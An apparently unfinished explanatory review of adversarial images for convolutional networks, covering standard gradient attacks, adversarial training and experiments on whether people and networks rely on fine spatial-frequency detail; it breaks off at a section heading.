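# Why convolutional networks respond to fine texture, and whether this explains adversarial images

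## Images, frequencies and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network assigns it to the wrong class. Much of the research on such images concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which classify pictures by sliding small learned filters across them. One explanation of why the alterations work is that CNNs rely partly on fine detail that people ignore, namely rapid variation from pixel to pixel, so an attacker can change what the network uses and leave the picture looking the same. This explanation takes its ideas and terms from the study of attacks and from the much older analysis of images as sums of waves.

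### Small changes that mislead networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered adversarial examples and named them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used AlexNet, a CNN trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. For a photograph that AlexNet classified correctly, they picked a wrong class and searched for the smallest change that would make AlexNet choose it. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, the wrong class was "ostrich", and AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples. The typical change was therefore less than two of the 1/255 steps in which an ordinary image file stores brightness.

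Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do. Szegedy and colleagues found that a network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after they added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable. Tailored changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of the change across all the pixels matters much more than its size.

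The changes also carried over between networks. When digits were altered to cause errors in one small network, a second network with fewer units per layer misclassified 20.3% of them. It misclassified none of the digits when they were altered with slightly larger random noise instead. Networks trained on separate halves of the data also shared many adversarial examples. An explanation therefore has to involve the data or something that networks have in common, rather than chance features of a single training run.

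### Budgets and attacks

A network receives an image as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each pixel and colour channel. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 entries. An image from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes, has 3,072. An adversarial perturbation δ is another list of the same length that the attacker adds to the image x to get x + δ.

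Researchers usually measure δ by one of two norms. The l2 norm is straight-line length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), and the l∞ norm is the size of the largest entry, max |δᵢ|. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use. With an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the attacker can move one entry by half the brightness range or all 3,072 by about 2.3/255 each. Under an l∞ budget, each entry may move by up to ε, however much the others move. The usual l∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 (1.6% of the brightness range) for ImageNet.

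Neither norm accounts for frequency. Brightening a whole image by 4/255 is the same size of change under both norms as adding a chessboard pattern of +4/255 and −4/255. So if adversarial perturbations turn out to be mostly fine-grained, the limit on their size is not the reason.

Most attacks find δ from the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and the gradient shows how it would respond to a small change in each pixel value. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the quickest version, the fast gradient sign method:

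1. Compute the gradient of the loss L for the image x and its correct label y.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.
3. Multiply by ε and add the result to the image: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).
4. Clip any value that has left the valid brightness range, a practical step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) spells out.

Their best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet, another ImageNet CNN, with ε = 0.007, about one brightness step. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes how the network's label for a photograph of a panda changed to "gibbon". Because such a crude method worked, Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that networks behave almost linearly, so that tiny changes to many pixels add up.

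One large step can overshoot, because the gradient changes along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent, a repeated version with smaller steps, the standard test:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Take a step of size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, and clip to the valid range.
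4. Recompute the gradient at the new point and repeat.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used 20 gradient steps of 2/255 in its hardest CIFAR-10 test and limited the total change to each pixel value to 8/255. It also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. Based on this, it conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

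### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers can't test every perturbation, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the images still classified correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that this gives an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors. The result can vary a lot between attacks, so a robustness figure means little unless the attack is named. For one wide CNN, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives 48.4% on ImageNet images under projected gradient descent and 42.4% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

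Without special training, robust accuracy is usually close to zero. Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard CNN that classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

The main remedy is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues defined its goal as finding the weights θ that minimise the average, over the data, of the worst loss that a perturbation δ within the budget can cause, or min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]. Each round alters the training images to raise the network's loss, then trains the network on the altered images with their correct labels. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.8% under their hardest attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered that accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

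Adversarial images remain a problem even for models trained to resist them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with their ordinary counterparts. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison, a CNN, kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the best ImageNet model kept 62.12% at 4/255. On ImageNet, the robust models' accuracy on unaltered images was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models with the same architecture. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are also vulnerable. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) had full access to two such models and could often make them describe a different object without exceeding 4/255.

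### An image as a sum of waves

The frequency explanation describes an image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels. *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* (Field, 1987) gives the example of a row of 18 pixels, which can be described completely by either 18 brightness values or the strengths of the 9 sine waves and 9 cosine waves that add up to the same row. The Fourier transform converts the brightness values into wave strengths without losing any information. In a full picture, the waves are striped patterns at every orientation, some broad and some narrow.

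The spatial frequency of a wave is the number of times it goes from bright to dark and back across the image, measured in cycles per image. Each cycle needs at least one bright and one dark pixel, so an image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles along a row. A wave of 2 or 3 cycles changes gradually across the image, while a wave of 112 cycles alternates between bright and dark from each pixel to the next.

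In natural photographs, the power of these waves (the square of their amplitude) usually falls in a regular way as frequency rises. Field found that it fell roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency, in six photographs of natural scenes from England and Greece. He expected exceptions, such as a field of grass or the night sky. The rule has held up well in other collections. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, recount a similar law in Ruderman and Bialek's photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in New Jersey. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) gives an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 for a scene in the Okavango Delta, and *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a slope near −2 over more than a tenfold range of frequency. Power can fall faster in small pictures of mixed subjects. Randono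 (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, fitted a drop of about 1/f³ to a set of 96 × 96 images.

Under the 1/f² rule, a wave at 112 cycles per image has 1/256 of the power of a wave at 7 cycles, and a sixteenth of its amplitude. Each fine wave is therefore faint and can be overwritten with a small change, but higher octaves (doublings of frequency) contain more distinct waves. Their number grows as f², which cancels the fall in power, so Field's photographs had roughly equal energy in each octave. Erasing everything between 56 and 112 cycles would take about as large a change, in l2 terms, as erasing everything between 7 and 14. An attack that changes fine detail only slightly has to be selective, reversing the particular patterns on which a network relies.

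Experiments on this question often split an image into a low-frequency and a high-frequency component. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) take the image's Fourier transform, keep only the waves up to a cut-off frequency r, and convert the result back into an image. This gives the low-frequency component, which looks like a blurred copy of the original if r is small. Converting the discarded waves back in the same way gives the high-frequency component. The experimenter chooses the cut-off, and different cut-offs may give different results.

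### A filter's response to frequency

Convolution affects some frequencies more than others. The network places a filter, which is a short list of weights, over neighbouring pixels, multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds the products. It then moves the filter along one pixel and repeats.

Suppose a flat grey row of pixels has brightness 0.5 everywhere, and an alternating perturbation changes the values to 0.5 + ε, 0.5 − ε, 0.5 + ε, and so on. The filter [1, −1] subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it. This gives zero everywhere on the flat row and 2ε, −2ε, 2ε, and so on, on the perturbed row, so the filter removes the grey and doubles the perturbation. The filter [½, ½] averages neighbouring pixels, which gives 0.5 everywhere on the perturbed row and removes the perturbation. A network whose first layer contained only averaging filters of this kind could not respond to the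 alternating pattern, whereas a difference filter would pass only the pattern from this row to the next layer.

Each filter scales the amplitude of waves between the two extremes by an intermediate factor. In a row of 224 pixels, [1, −1] multiplies the amplitude of a wave with f cycles by 2 sin(πf/224), and [½, ½] multiplies it by cos(πf/224).

| Cycles per image | Effect of [1, −1] | Effect of [½, ½] |
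|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | × 0 | × 1 |
| 7 | × 0.20 | × 1.00 |
| 28 | × 0.77 | × 0.92 |
| 56 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 112 (alternating) | × 2 | × 0 |

The difference filter's gain rises with frequency nearly as fast as wave amplitudes in natural photographs fall. Fine waves that are sixteen times weaker than coarse ones in the photograph are therefore about as strong as the coarse ones after filtering.

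This is a simple case of the convolution theorem, by which convolving an image with a filter is equivalent to multiplying each of the image's waves by a fixed factor. Wang and colleagues add that smooth filters, whose neighbouring weights are similar, have small factors at high frequencies. They also note that the relationship holds only for the first layer, which acts on the image itself. Later layers act on what earlier ones have transformed, so nobody can infer a whole network's frequency preferences from its filters. Because a CNN learns its weights, convolution allows sensitivity to fine detail but doesn't guarantee it.

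### The argument and its rivals

Wang and colleagues reason that people assign the labels in a dataset from what people can see, while training rewards a network for using any pattern that goes with those labels. If fine detail goes with them too, the network may learn it, and an attacker can then alter it unnoticed. They offer this as one explanation of adversarial images among others. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

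1. Fine detail predicts labels, in new photographs as well as in the training set.
2. Trained CNNs use it when they classify.
3. People do not.
4. Adversarial perturbations work by changing it.

Fine detail here means high spatial frequency. This overlaps with texture but is not the same, because a texture can be quite coarse, like the patches on a giraffe.

The argument depends most on the last premise. Even if fine detail predicts labels, networks use it and people ignore it, attacks might still work through faint, broad changes of shading. The premise that people ignore fine detail could mean that they cannot see it or, more weakly, that they see it but do not need it to recognise a dog. People also need not be blind to high frequencies to miss a perturbation, since a change of one or two brightness steps may be too slight to notice at any frequency.

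Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered adversarial examples, found them for every digit classifier in their main experiments, although none of these classifiers contained convolutions and three were linear models. The digit classifiers did need larger changes, between 0.058 and 0.14 compared with 0.0065 for AlexNet, but digits and photographs are hardly comparable. Convolution therefore cannot be what makes adversarial images possible. At most, it helps to explain why such small changes fool networks trained on photographs.

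The main competing explanations do not depend on frequency. According to the geometric explanation, an input with many thousands of dimensions can change in so many directions that almost any image lies close to a region the network assigns to another class. Another explanation holds that networks learn patterns, fine or coarse, that do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. A third holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and a small change to several can activate an unrelated one.

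These accounts can be true together, since a predictive pattern that can be reversed may well be fine-grained. The frequency argument goes further than the others in a way that experiments can test. If it is right, attacks restricted to coarse changes should mostly fail, and a network that doesn't use fine detail should be hard to mislead.

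## Which spatial frequencies people and networks need to recognise objects

The premise that people do not use fine detail could mean that they cannot see it, that they see it but do not need it to recognise a dog, or that they use it to judge texture, such as whether a coat is curly or smooth, but can name the animal without it. An attacker would gain most if fine detail were invisible, because a perturbation made of it could then be as strong as the attacker liked. If people see fine detail but don't need it, a strong perturbation would look like dirt on the picture, and they would still recognise the dog.

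### What the eye can resolve

Whether someone can see stripes depends on how fine the stripes are and on their contrast. Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, defined contrast as the highest luminance minus the lowest, divided by twice the mean. Acting as their own subjects, they adjusted the contrast of stripes on a screen until they could barely see them. Contrast sensitivity is the reciprocal of this threshold contrast. For a patch of stripes 2° wide, sensitivity peaked at 4 cycles per degree and fell for coarser and finer stripes.

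Spatial frequency can be measured in cycles per image, which describe the picture itself, or in cycles per degree, which describe the pattern that reaches the eye. Dividing cycles per image by the picture's width in degrees of visual angle gives cycles per degree. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, showed people pictures 6° wide and wrote that the customary maximum width is 3°. For a picture 224 pixels wide, these two widths give the following values.

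| Cycles per image | Cycles per degree at 6° | Cycles per degree at 3° |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 28 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 56 | 9.3 | 18.7 |
| 112 (finest possible) | 18.7 | 37.3 |

All of these frequencies are within normal acuity. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, moved a display towards and away from 18 observers and found an average limit of 94 pixels per degree for black-and-white patterns, or 47 cycles per degree, since each cycle takes two pixels. A picture 224 pixels wide would have to shrink to about 2.4° of visual angle before the average observer lost its finest waves. The claim that fine detail is invisible is therefore false for pictures of ordinary size, at least when the detail has high contrast.

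Adversarial perturbations have low contrast. Alternating stripes of +4/255 and −4/255 on a mid-grey background have a contrast of about 3% if luminance is proportional to pixel value, and roughly twice that on an ordinary screen. The contrast people need also rises steeply with spatial frequency. In the model Ashraf and colleagues fitted to their data, each additional cycle per degree multiplies the required contrast by the same factor.

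An experiment by Campbell and Robson shows that low contrast can hide a fine pattern even when the eye can resolve it. Stripes with sharp edges are the sum of a smooth wave and a series of finer, weaker ones, the strongest of which has three times the frequency and a third of the amplitude. Campbell and Robson could not tell sharp-edged stripes from smooth ones until the contrast was high enough for that finer wave to be visible on its own. For stripes at 8 cycles per degree, this took about 40 times the contrast at which the stripes first became visible. The finer wave, at 24 cycles per degree, therefore needed about 13 times as much contrast as a wave at 8.

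An attacker who works in fine detail can therefore make larger changes unnoticed, but people still notice changes that are large enough. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people asked to spot adversarial images did poorly when the perturbation budget was small and much better when it was large. According to the paper, perturbations at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, are too easy to notice for the attack to count as a real success.

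### Masking one band at a time

People may see a band of frequencies and still not use it to recognise objects. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, investigated this with critical-band masking, a method that began in hearing research and that vision scientists later applied to letters. The experimenter adds noise to one band at a time and finds out how much it takes to prevent recognition. If a little is enough, the observer depends on that band. Subramanian and colleagues gave the same task to 14 people and 76 networks:

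1. Take 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Crop them to 224 × 224 pixels, turn them grey and reduce their contrast to 20% of the original, so that strong noise doesn't push pixels past black or white.
2. Generate random noise and keep only the waves in one octave-wide band. The seven bands had their centres at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image.
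3. Add the noise to a photograph at one of four strengths, with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, or add none.
4. Have the observer choose one of the 16 categories. People had as long as they liked. For networks, the experimenters averaged the probabilities of the ImageNet classes within each category and took the highest average.
5. For each band, find the noise strength that brings accuracy down to 50%.
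6. Fit a bell-shaped curve to the seven results, with frequency measured in octaves. This curve is the observer's spatial-frequency channel, and its width at half its height is the bandwidth.

The noise was equally strong in every band. Natural photographs have roughly equal energy in each octave, so the noise did not obviously mask some bands more than others.

The human channel was one octave wide, from 28 to 56 cycles per image, with its centre at 39.6. People had earlier shown similarly narrow channels for letters and plain stripes. Noise outside the 28 to 56 range had little effect, even in the coarsest bands, so it is misleading to say that people rely on low frequencies. Part of the confusion comes from the terms themselves. *Early and late effects of objecthood and spatial frequency on event-related potentials* points out that studies draw the line between low and high frequencies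 in very different places and seldom justify their choice.

All 76 networks had wider channels than people do, from 2.30 to 5.98 octaves. The fitted channel for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, is centred at 39 cycles per image, almost exactly where the human channel is. But it is four octaves wide, so it extends from about 10 cycles per image to beyond the finest detail the image can hold. The 76 networks included vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate them all to one another, so wide channels aren't unique to convolutional networks.

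These results only partly support the frequency explanation. Noise above 56 cycles per image disrupts networks more than people, as the explanation requires. But noise between 10 and 28 cycles per image does too, so an attacker looking for patterns that matter to a network and not to people could also look in that range.

### A lower and wider human channel

The human bandwidth of exactly one octave is less precise than it looks, because the width of the fitted curve depends on just two bands. The bands were an octave apart, and the curve peaks midway between two of them, falling to half its height in both and almost to zero in the next band on either side. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted a curve to each person separately, the bandwidths averaged 1.43 octaves.

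Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 14 people's answers in *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*. Using a different model, they estimated that the channel is 1.5 octaves wide and that noise near 14 cycles per image impairs recognition most. That frequency is about an octave and a half below the 2023 estimate, and much of the range from 28 to 56 cycles per image now falls outside the channel. The new estimate is also closer to the band for faces, which *Face Recognition in the Machine Reveals Properties of Human Face Recognition* gives as 10 to 15 cycles per face and about two octaves wide.

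The new analysis also defined width differently, as the range of spatial frequencies over which the noise power needed to halve accuracy is at most twice its minimum. The paper compares the resulting 1.5 octaves with about four octaves for networks, a figure from the 2023 study, which used the older definition. Networks probably do have wider channels, but the ratio of the two figures is a poor measure of how much wider.

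For letters, the noise frequency that most impairs recognition changes with letter size, whether it is measured in cycles per image or in cycles per degree. Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues mention preliminary signs that the same holds for photographs. A channel given in cycles per image may therefore also hold only for pictures of about the size that the 14 online participants saw.

The 2026 paper also looked for the channel in the brain. Ten people lay in a scanner and looked at noisy pictures while they performed an unrelated task, and a computer classifier predicted from their brain activity which picture they were seeing. From V1, the first visual area of the cortex, up to the areas that respond to whole objects, noise interfered with the classifier only within a band about two octaves wide, centred near 19 cycles per image. The brain's response to noise on its own covered two octaves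 in V1 but about five in the later areas, mostly because they also responded to coarser noise. The brain can therefore respond to frequencies that matter little for recognition, which fits the claim that people see some detail without needing it.

### Channel width, shape bias and robustness

If narrow channels protect people from adversarial images, networks with narrower channels should behave more like people, and on one measure, shape bias, they do. Shape bias is measured with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. It is the share of images classified by shape, out of those classified by either shape or texture. It is about 0.99 for people and was between 0.1 and 0.2 for most of the networks that Subramanian and colleagues tested. Networks with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias, and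 bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation between networks. Bandwidth, centre frequency and peak sensitivity to noise together accounted for 51%.

Subramanian and colleagues attacked the networks by projected gradient descent with an l∞ budget of 0.1, more than six times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet. Among networks without adversarial training, those with narrower channels tended to be more robust. Among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones had wider channels, and the three channel properties together accounted for 66% of the differences in accuracy under attack. These networks were versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, so the training itself must have widened the channel. It therefore made the networks more robust but less like people in channel width.

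The 66% figure is based on at most ten adversarially trained versions. The supplement lists the three most strongly trained among the networks that were too inaccurate on low-contrast grey pictures to test, but the main text reports that one of those three had the widest channel of all. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a weaker attack, at the usual budget of 4/255, the link between channel width and robustness among these versions disappeared. They suspect that this attack could no longer separate the versions because even light adversarial training was enough to withstand it.

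None of this supports the paper's suggestion that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) later trained networks to favour the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image, and robustness did not improve.

### Removing a band instead of masking it

Filtering a band out of a picture leads to a different conclusion from adding noise to that band. Klein and colleagues blurred photographs by averaging each pixel with its neighbours, using bell-shaped weights with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. In a 224-pixel picture, this multiplies the amplitude of a wave with f cycles by exp(−2π² · 5² · f²/224²). The factor is 0.62 at 7 cycles per image, 0.15 at 14 and 0.0004 at 28. The blur therefore removed almost all of the band that the 2023 study found to be essential. But people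 who saw the blurred pictures for about a quarter of a second still chose the right one of eight categories 87% of the time, compared with 95% for intact pictures and 12.5% for guessing.

Noise adds false patterns to a band that the observer is still trying to use, whereas blur removes the band and leaves coarser ones intact, so the observer can switch to those. People seem to make such a switch with letters. Young and Smithson (2014), in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions*, describe earlier work in which filtering the letters changed the channel that people used to identify them. Masking therefore shows which band people rely on when all are available, while filtering shows which bands are enough. The experiments also differed in contrast and in the number of categories, which may account for some of the gap.

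People can recognise objects without fine detail, but less accurately. Blur lowered their accuracy by eight percentage points even at the longest viewing time, and at shorter times they found it clearly harder than added noise or loss of colour. Klein and colleagues speculate that the brain needs time to fill in the missing detail from prior knowledge.

Some networks recognise objects under the same blur nearly as well as people do. The most modern group that Klein and colleagues tested averaged 82.6% on the blurred pictures, and two networks trained on larger image collections hardly declined. Four older CNNs, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, did far worse. The comparison somewhat favours the networks, because most had already seen the photographs, which came from ImageNet's training set. Even so, dependence on fine detail varies widely between networks. Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues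 also acknowledge that recent models trained on very large collections may differ from the 76 tested in 2023.

### Fine detail that people do use

Oliva, Torralba and Schyns made hybrid images by blurring one picture, removing the coarse waves from another and adding the two together (*Hybrid images*, 2006). From close up, people see the fine picture, such as a tiger. From a few metres away they see the coarse one, for example a cheetah, and they find it almost impossible to switch between the two at will. The change happens because each wave has more cycles per degree when the print is further away. In a print that spans 6°, a wave of 48 cycles per image has 8 cycles per degree and is easy to see. At six times the distance, the print spans about 1° and the wave has about 48 cycles per degree, just past the average limit of acuity.

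Close up, people see the fine picture in a hybrid image even though the coarse one is fully available, so they can name objects from fine detail. Which picture they use also depends on viewing time and task. In an earlier experiment that Oliva and colleagues describe, people who saw a hybrid scene for 30 milliseconds named the coarse picture (below 8 cycles per image). After 150 milliseconds, they named the fine one (above 24 cycles per image) first. People who saw hybrid faces for 50 milliseconds judged emotion from the coarse face, but used the coarse and fine faces equally often to judge whether the face was a man's or a woman's. They did not notice that there were two faces. People may not always go from coarse to fine, since *Attention to local and global levels of hierarchical Navon figures* found observers more sensitive to the fine scene overall, with no significant effect of viewing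 time.

The fine component of a hybrid image looks like a line drawing, because sharp contours contain high frequencies as well as low ones. Fine detail can therefore show shape as well as texture. The claim that people use coarse shape and networks use fine texture confuses the difference between coarse and fine with the difference between shape and texture.

People depend heavily on fine detail when they judge texture. In *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies*, Lieber, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked three observers to distinguish synthetic textures from noise that matched them in power at every frequency. The observers therefore couldn't rely on mean brightness or coarseness and had to detect how the parts of the pattern fitted together. The researchers varied how natural the textures looked and measured the lowest level of naturalness that each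 observer could detect. Blurring the pictures made the observers less sensitive, especially when it removed the high frequencies.

A model based only on the images showed the same dependence on fine detail, because the fine bands contained more of the information that distinguished the textures from noise. People used the available information about equally efficiently at every frequency up to their acuity limit for texture. Lieber and colleagues conclude that the reliance on fine detail came from the images, not the visual system.

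The same reasoning may apply to naming objects. Lieber and colleagues cite earlier work in which people needed higher frequencies to tell two breeds of dog apart than to tell dogs from cats. The 14 people in the masking study only had to recognise a dog as a dog, whereas most of the networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include many separate breeds. Some of the extra width of the networks' channels may therefore come from training on a harder task, for which people would also need finer detail.

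## Whether fine detail predicts labels and networks use it

Fine detail could predict labels in new photographs even if ordinary networks make little use of it, and a network could depend on fine detail that adds almost nothing to the coarse part of the picture. Researchers test whether fine detail predicts labels by training a network on that detail alone, and whether networks use it by training one on normal pictures and then removing the detail. Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, whose 32 × 32 pictures hold at most 16 cycles along a row and about 22 along a diagonal. The cut-offs r below are in cycles per image.

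### When training and test images differ

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked how CNNs could classify new photographs so well yet misclassify adversarially perturbed ones. They suspected that training and test photographs share superficial statistics, which a network can learn without learning much about the objects. To test this, they made two altered copies of CIFAR-10. In one, they kept only waves of up to 11 cycles. In the other, they removed a random tenth or so of the waves, both coarse and fine, and removed the same ones from every picture. People could still easily recognise the objects in both copies.

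They then trained networks on each version and tested them on all three. The error rates for a 200-layer CNN were as follows:

| Training images | Normal test images | Low-frequency test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-frequency | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

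The network trained on normal pictures made more than four times as many errors when the finest waves were removed, so it had been using them. It hardly needed them, though, because a network trained without those waves misclassified only 6.4% of normal pictures, about one percentage point more than the first network. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports a more extreme case. With everything above 5 cycles removed, a standard CIFAR-10 network classified 18.6% of the pictures correctly, while one trained to favour low frequencies classified 78.3% correctly.

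The table is weaker evidence about fine detail, because removing random waves also doubled the errors, and many of those waves were coarse. Jo and Bengio drew a broader conclusion, that CNNs become tuned to whatever frequency statistics their training images have. Depth made little difference, since a 92-layer network lost 20 percentage points on the low-frequency pictures and the 200-layer one lost 18. Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap, but Jo and Bengio doubted that it taught the network anything deeper about objects. They compared it to adversarial training, which protects against the kinds of change it covers.

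### Pictures in which fine detail decides

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the frequency explanation, found CIFAR-10 pictures in which the predicted class follows the fine detail. They split each picture into low- and high-frequency components at r = 12 and gave both to a CNN trained on normal pictures. They show eight test pictures that the network classified correctly both whole and from the high-frequency components alone, though people can barely see anything in those components. The network misclassified the low-frequency components, which look almost the same as the originals. When the researchers split pictures with a standard noise-removal method instead, they found far fewer such cases, and inferred that the network was using more than random noise.

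These eight pictures are exceptions. Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, measured how often a normally trained CNN classified each component correctly over the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Random guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

| Cut-off r | Low-frequency component alone | High-frequency component alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.9% | 82.3% |
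| 8 | 32.1% | 41.0% |
| 12 | 81.5% | 15.9% |
| 16 | 90.7% | 11.4% |

At r = 12, the coarse component is usually enough for the network to classify a picture correctly, and the fine component is nearly useless on its own. The network classified 95.4% of whole pictures correctly, so removing the fine component lowered its accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Cases like the eight can come only from the minority of pictures for which the network needs the fine component.

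At r = 4 the result reverses, because the "high-frequency" component contains everything except crude blobs. Most of what this network uses therefore lies between 4 and 12 cycles, in the middle of the range. If only one cut-off is reported, the choice of cut-off can determine whether the network appears to depend on fine detail.

### How far away the coarse copy is

Wang and colleagues turned their examples into a formal argument that a network can't always be both accurate and robust. It rests on two assumptions. People perceive only the low-frequency component x_l of a picture x, whereas a CNN perceives both components. There is also at least one picture for which the network's answer to x differs from its answer to x_l. The argument then runs as follows:

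1. People give x_l the same label as x, because they see no difference.
2. The network gives x and x_l different labels, so if it is right about x, it is wrong about x_l.
3. If the perturbation budget ε is larger than the distance d(x, x_l), an attacker may replace x with x_l.
4. The network therefore can't be both accurate and robust on that picture.

The coarse copy is itself the adversarial image, so the attacker doesn't need a gradient. The first assumption is too strong, since people can see fine detail at ordinary sizes, but the argument only requires that people would give both pictures the same label. One such picture is enough, and Wang and colleagues found several.

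The condition on distance is the important one. In a 32 × 32 picture, waves above 12 cycles carry roughly 12% of the variance under the 1/f² rule for natural photographs, and about 2% under the steeper 1/f³ rule that Randono fitted to small pictures. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, removing these waves changes them by a root-mean-square amount of about 18/255 under the first rule or 7/255 under the second. Over all 3,072 values, the l2 distance is about 3.9 or 1.5, which is three to eight times a budget of 0.5.

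The l∞ distance is larger than the root-mean-square change because pixels at sharp edges change much more than the rest. Even under the steeper rule, it would normally exceed the usual attack limit of 8/255. So although the corollary is valid, for typical pictures it concerns much larger changes than attackers usually make. Within the usual limits, it would apply only to unusually smooth or faint pictures. Attackers might still succeed by altering a few fine patterns instead of erasing them all, but that needs separate evidence.

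### Learning from fine detail alone

Wang and colleagues trained separate networks on each component and tested them all on normal CIFAR-10 pictures to compare how well the two components generalise.

| Cut-off r | Trained on low frequencies | Trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Every network classified at least 93% of its training pictures correctly, so even the finest detail was enough to fit the training set. But networks trained on high frequencies did no better than guessing on normal test pictures once the cut-off reached 8. Wang and colleagues concluded that low-frequency patterns generalise much better.

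This seems to conflict with the eight pictures in which fine detail decided the answer, but the networks were trained differently. The one that classified the eight pictures was trained on whole photographs, so it could combine coarse and fine patterns. The networks in the right-hand column were trained without coarse shading, which makes up most of the contrast in a normal picture. They may have failed only because the coarse content was unfamiliar, not because fine detail carries no information about the label.

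Lin and colleagues' second experiment supports this reading. They replaced the coarse component of each training picture with one from a picture of another class but kept the original label, so a person would see an object that didn't match the label. Only the fine detail matched the labels, so the network learned to use it. It classified 64.2% of test pictures correctly from their high-frequency components at r = 12, compared with 15.9% for the ordinary network. Detail above 12 cycles therefore predicts labels in new pictures, and ordinary training leaves most of that information unused.

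Larger photographs give a similar result. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures that contained only high frequencies. Accuracy exceeded 50%, although the remaining detail was so faint that the researchers had to amplify it for readers to see it. Networks that received only blobs of colour still exceeded 30%.

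Some of this detail may reflect how people collected the photographs more than the objects in them. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), networks learned to identify which collection a picture came from. They were right 79.2% of the time using only waves above 40 cycles and 70.4% of the time using only the coarser ones. Fine detail that reflects a collection's cameras or image processing could predict labels in that collection's test set but fail on photographs from elsewhere. Experiments that take training and test pictures from the same collection can't show whether the predictive detail comes from the objects or from how the pictures were collected.

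### Smoothing the filters

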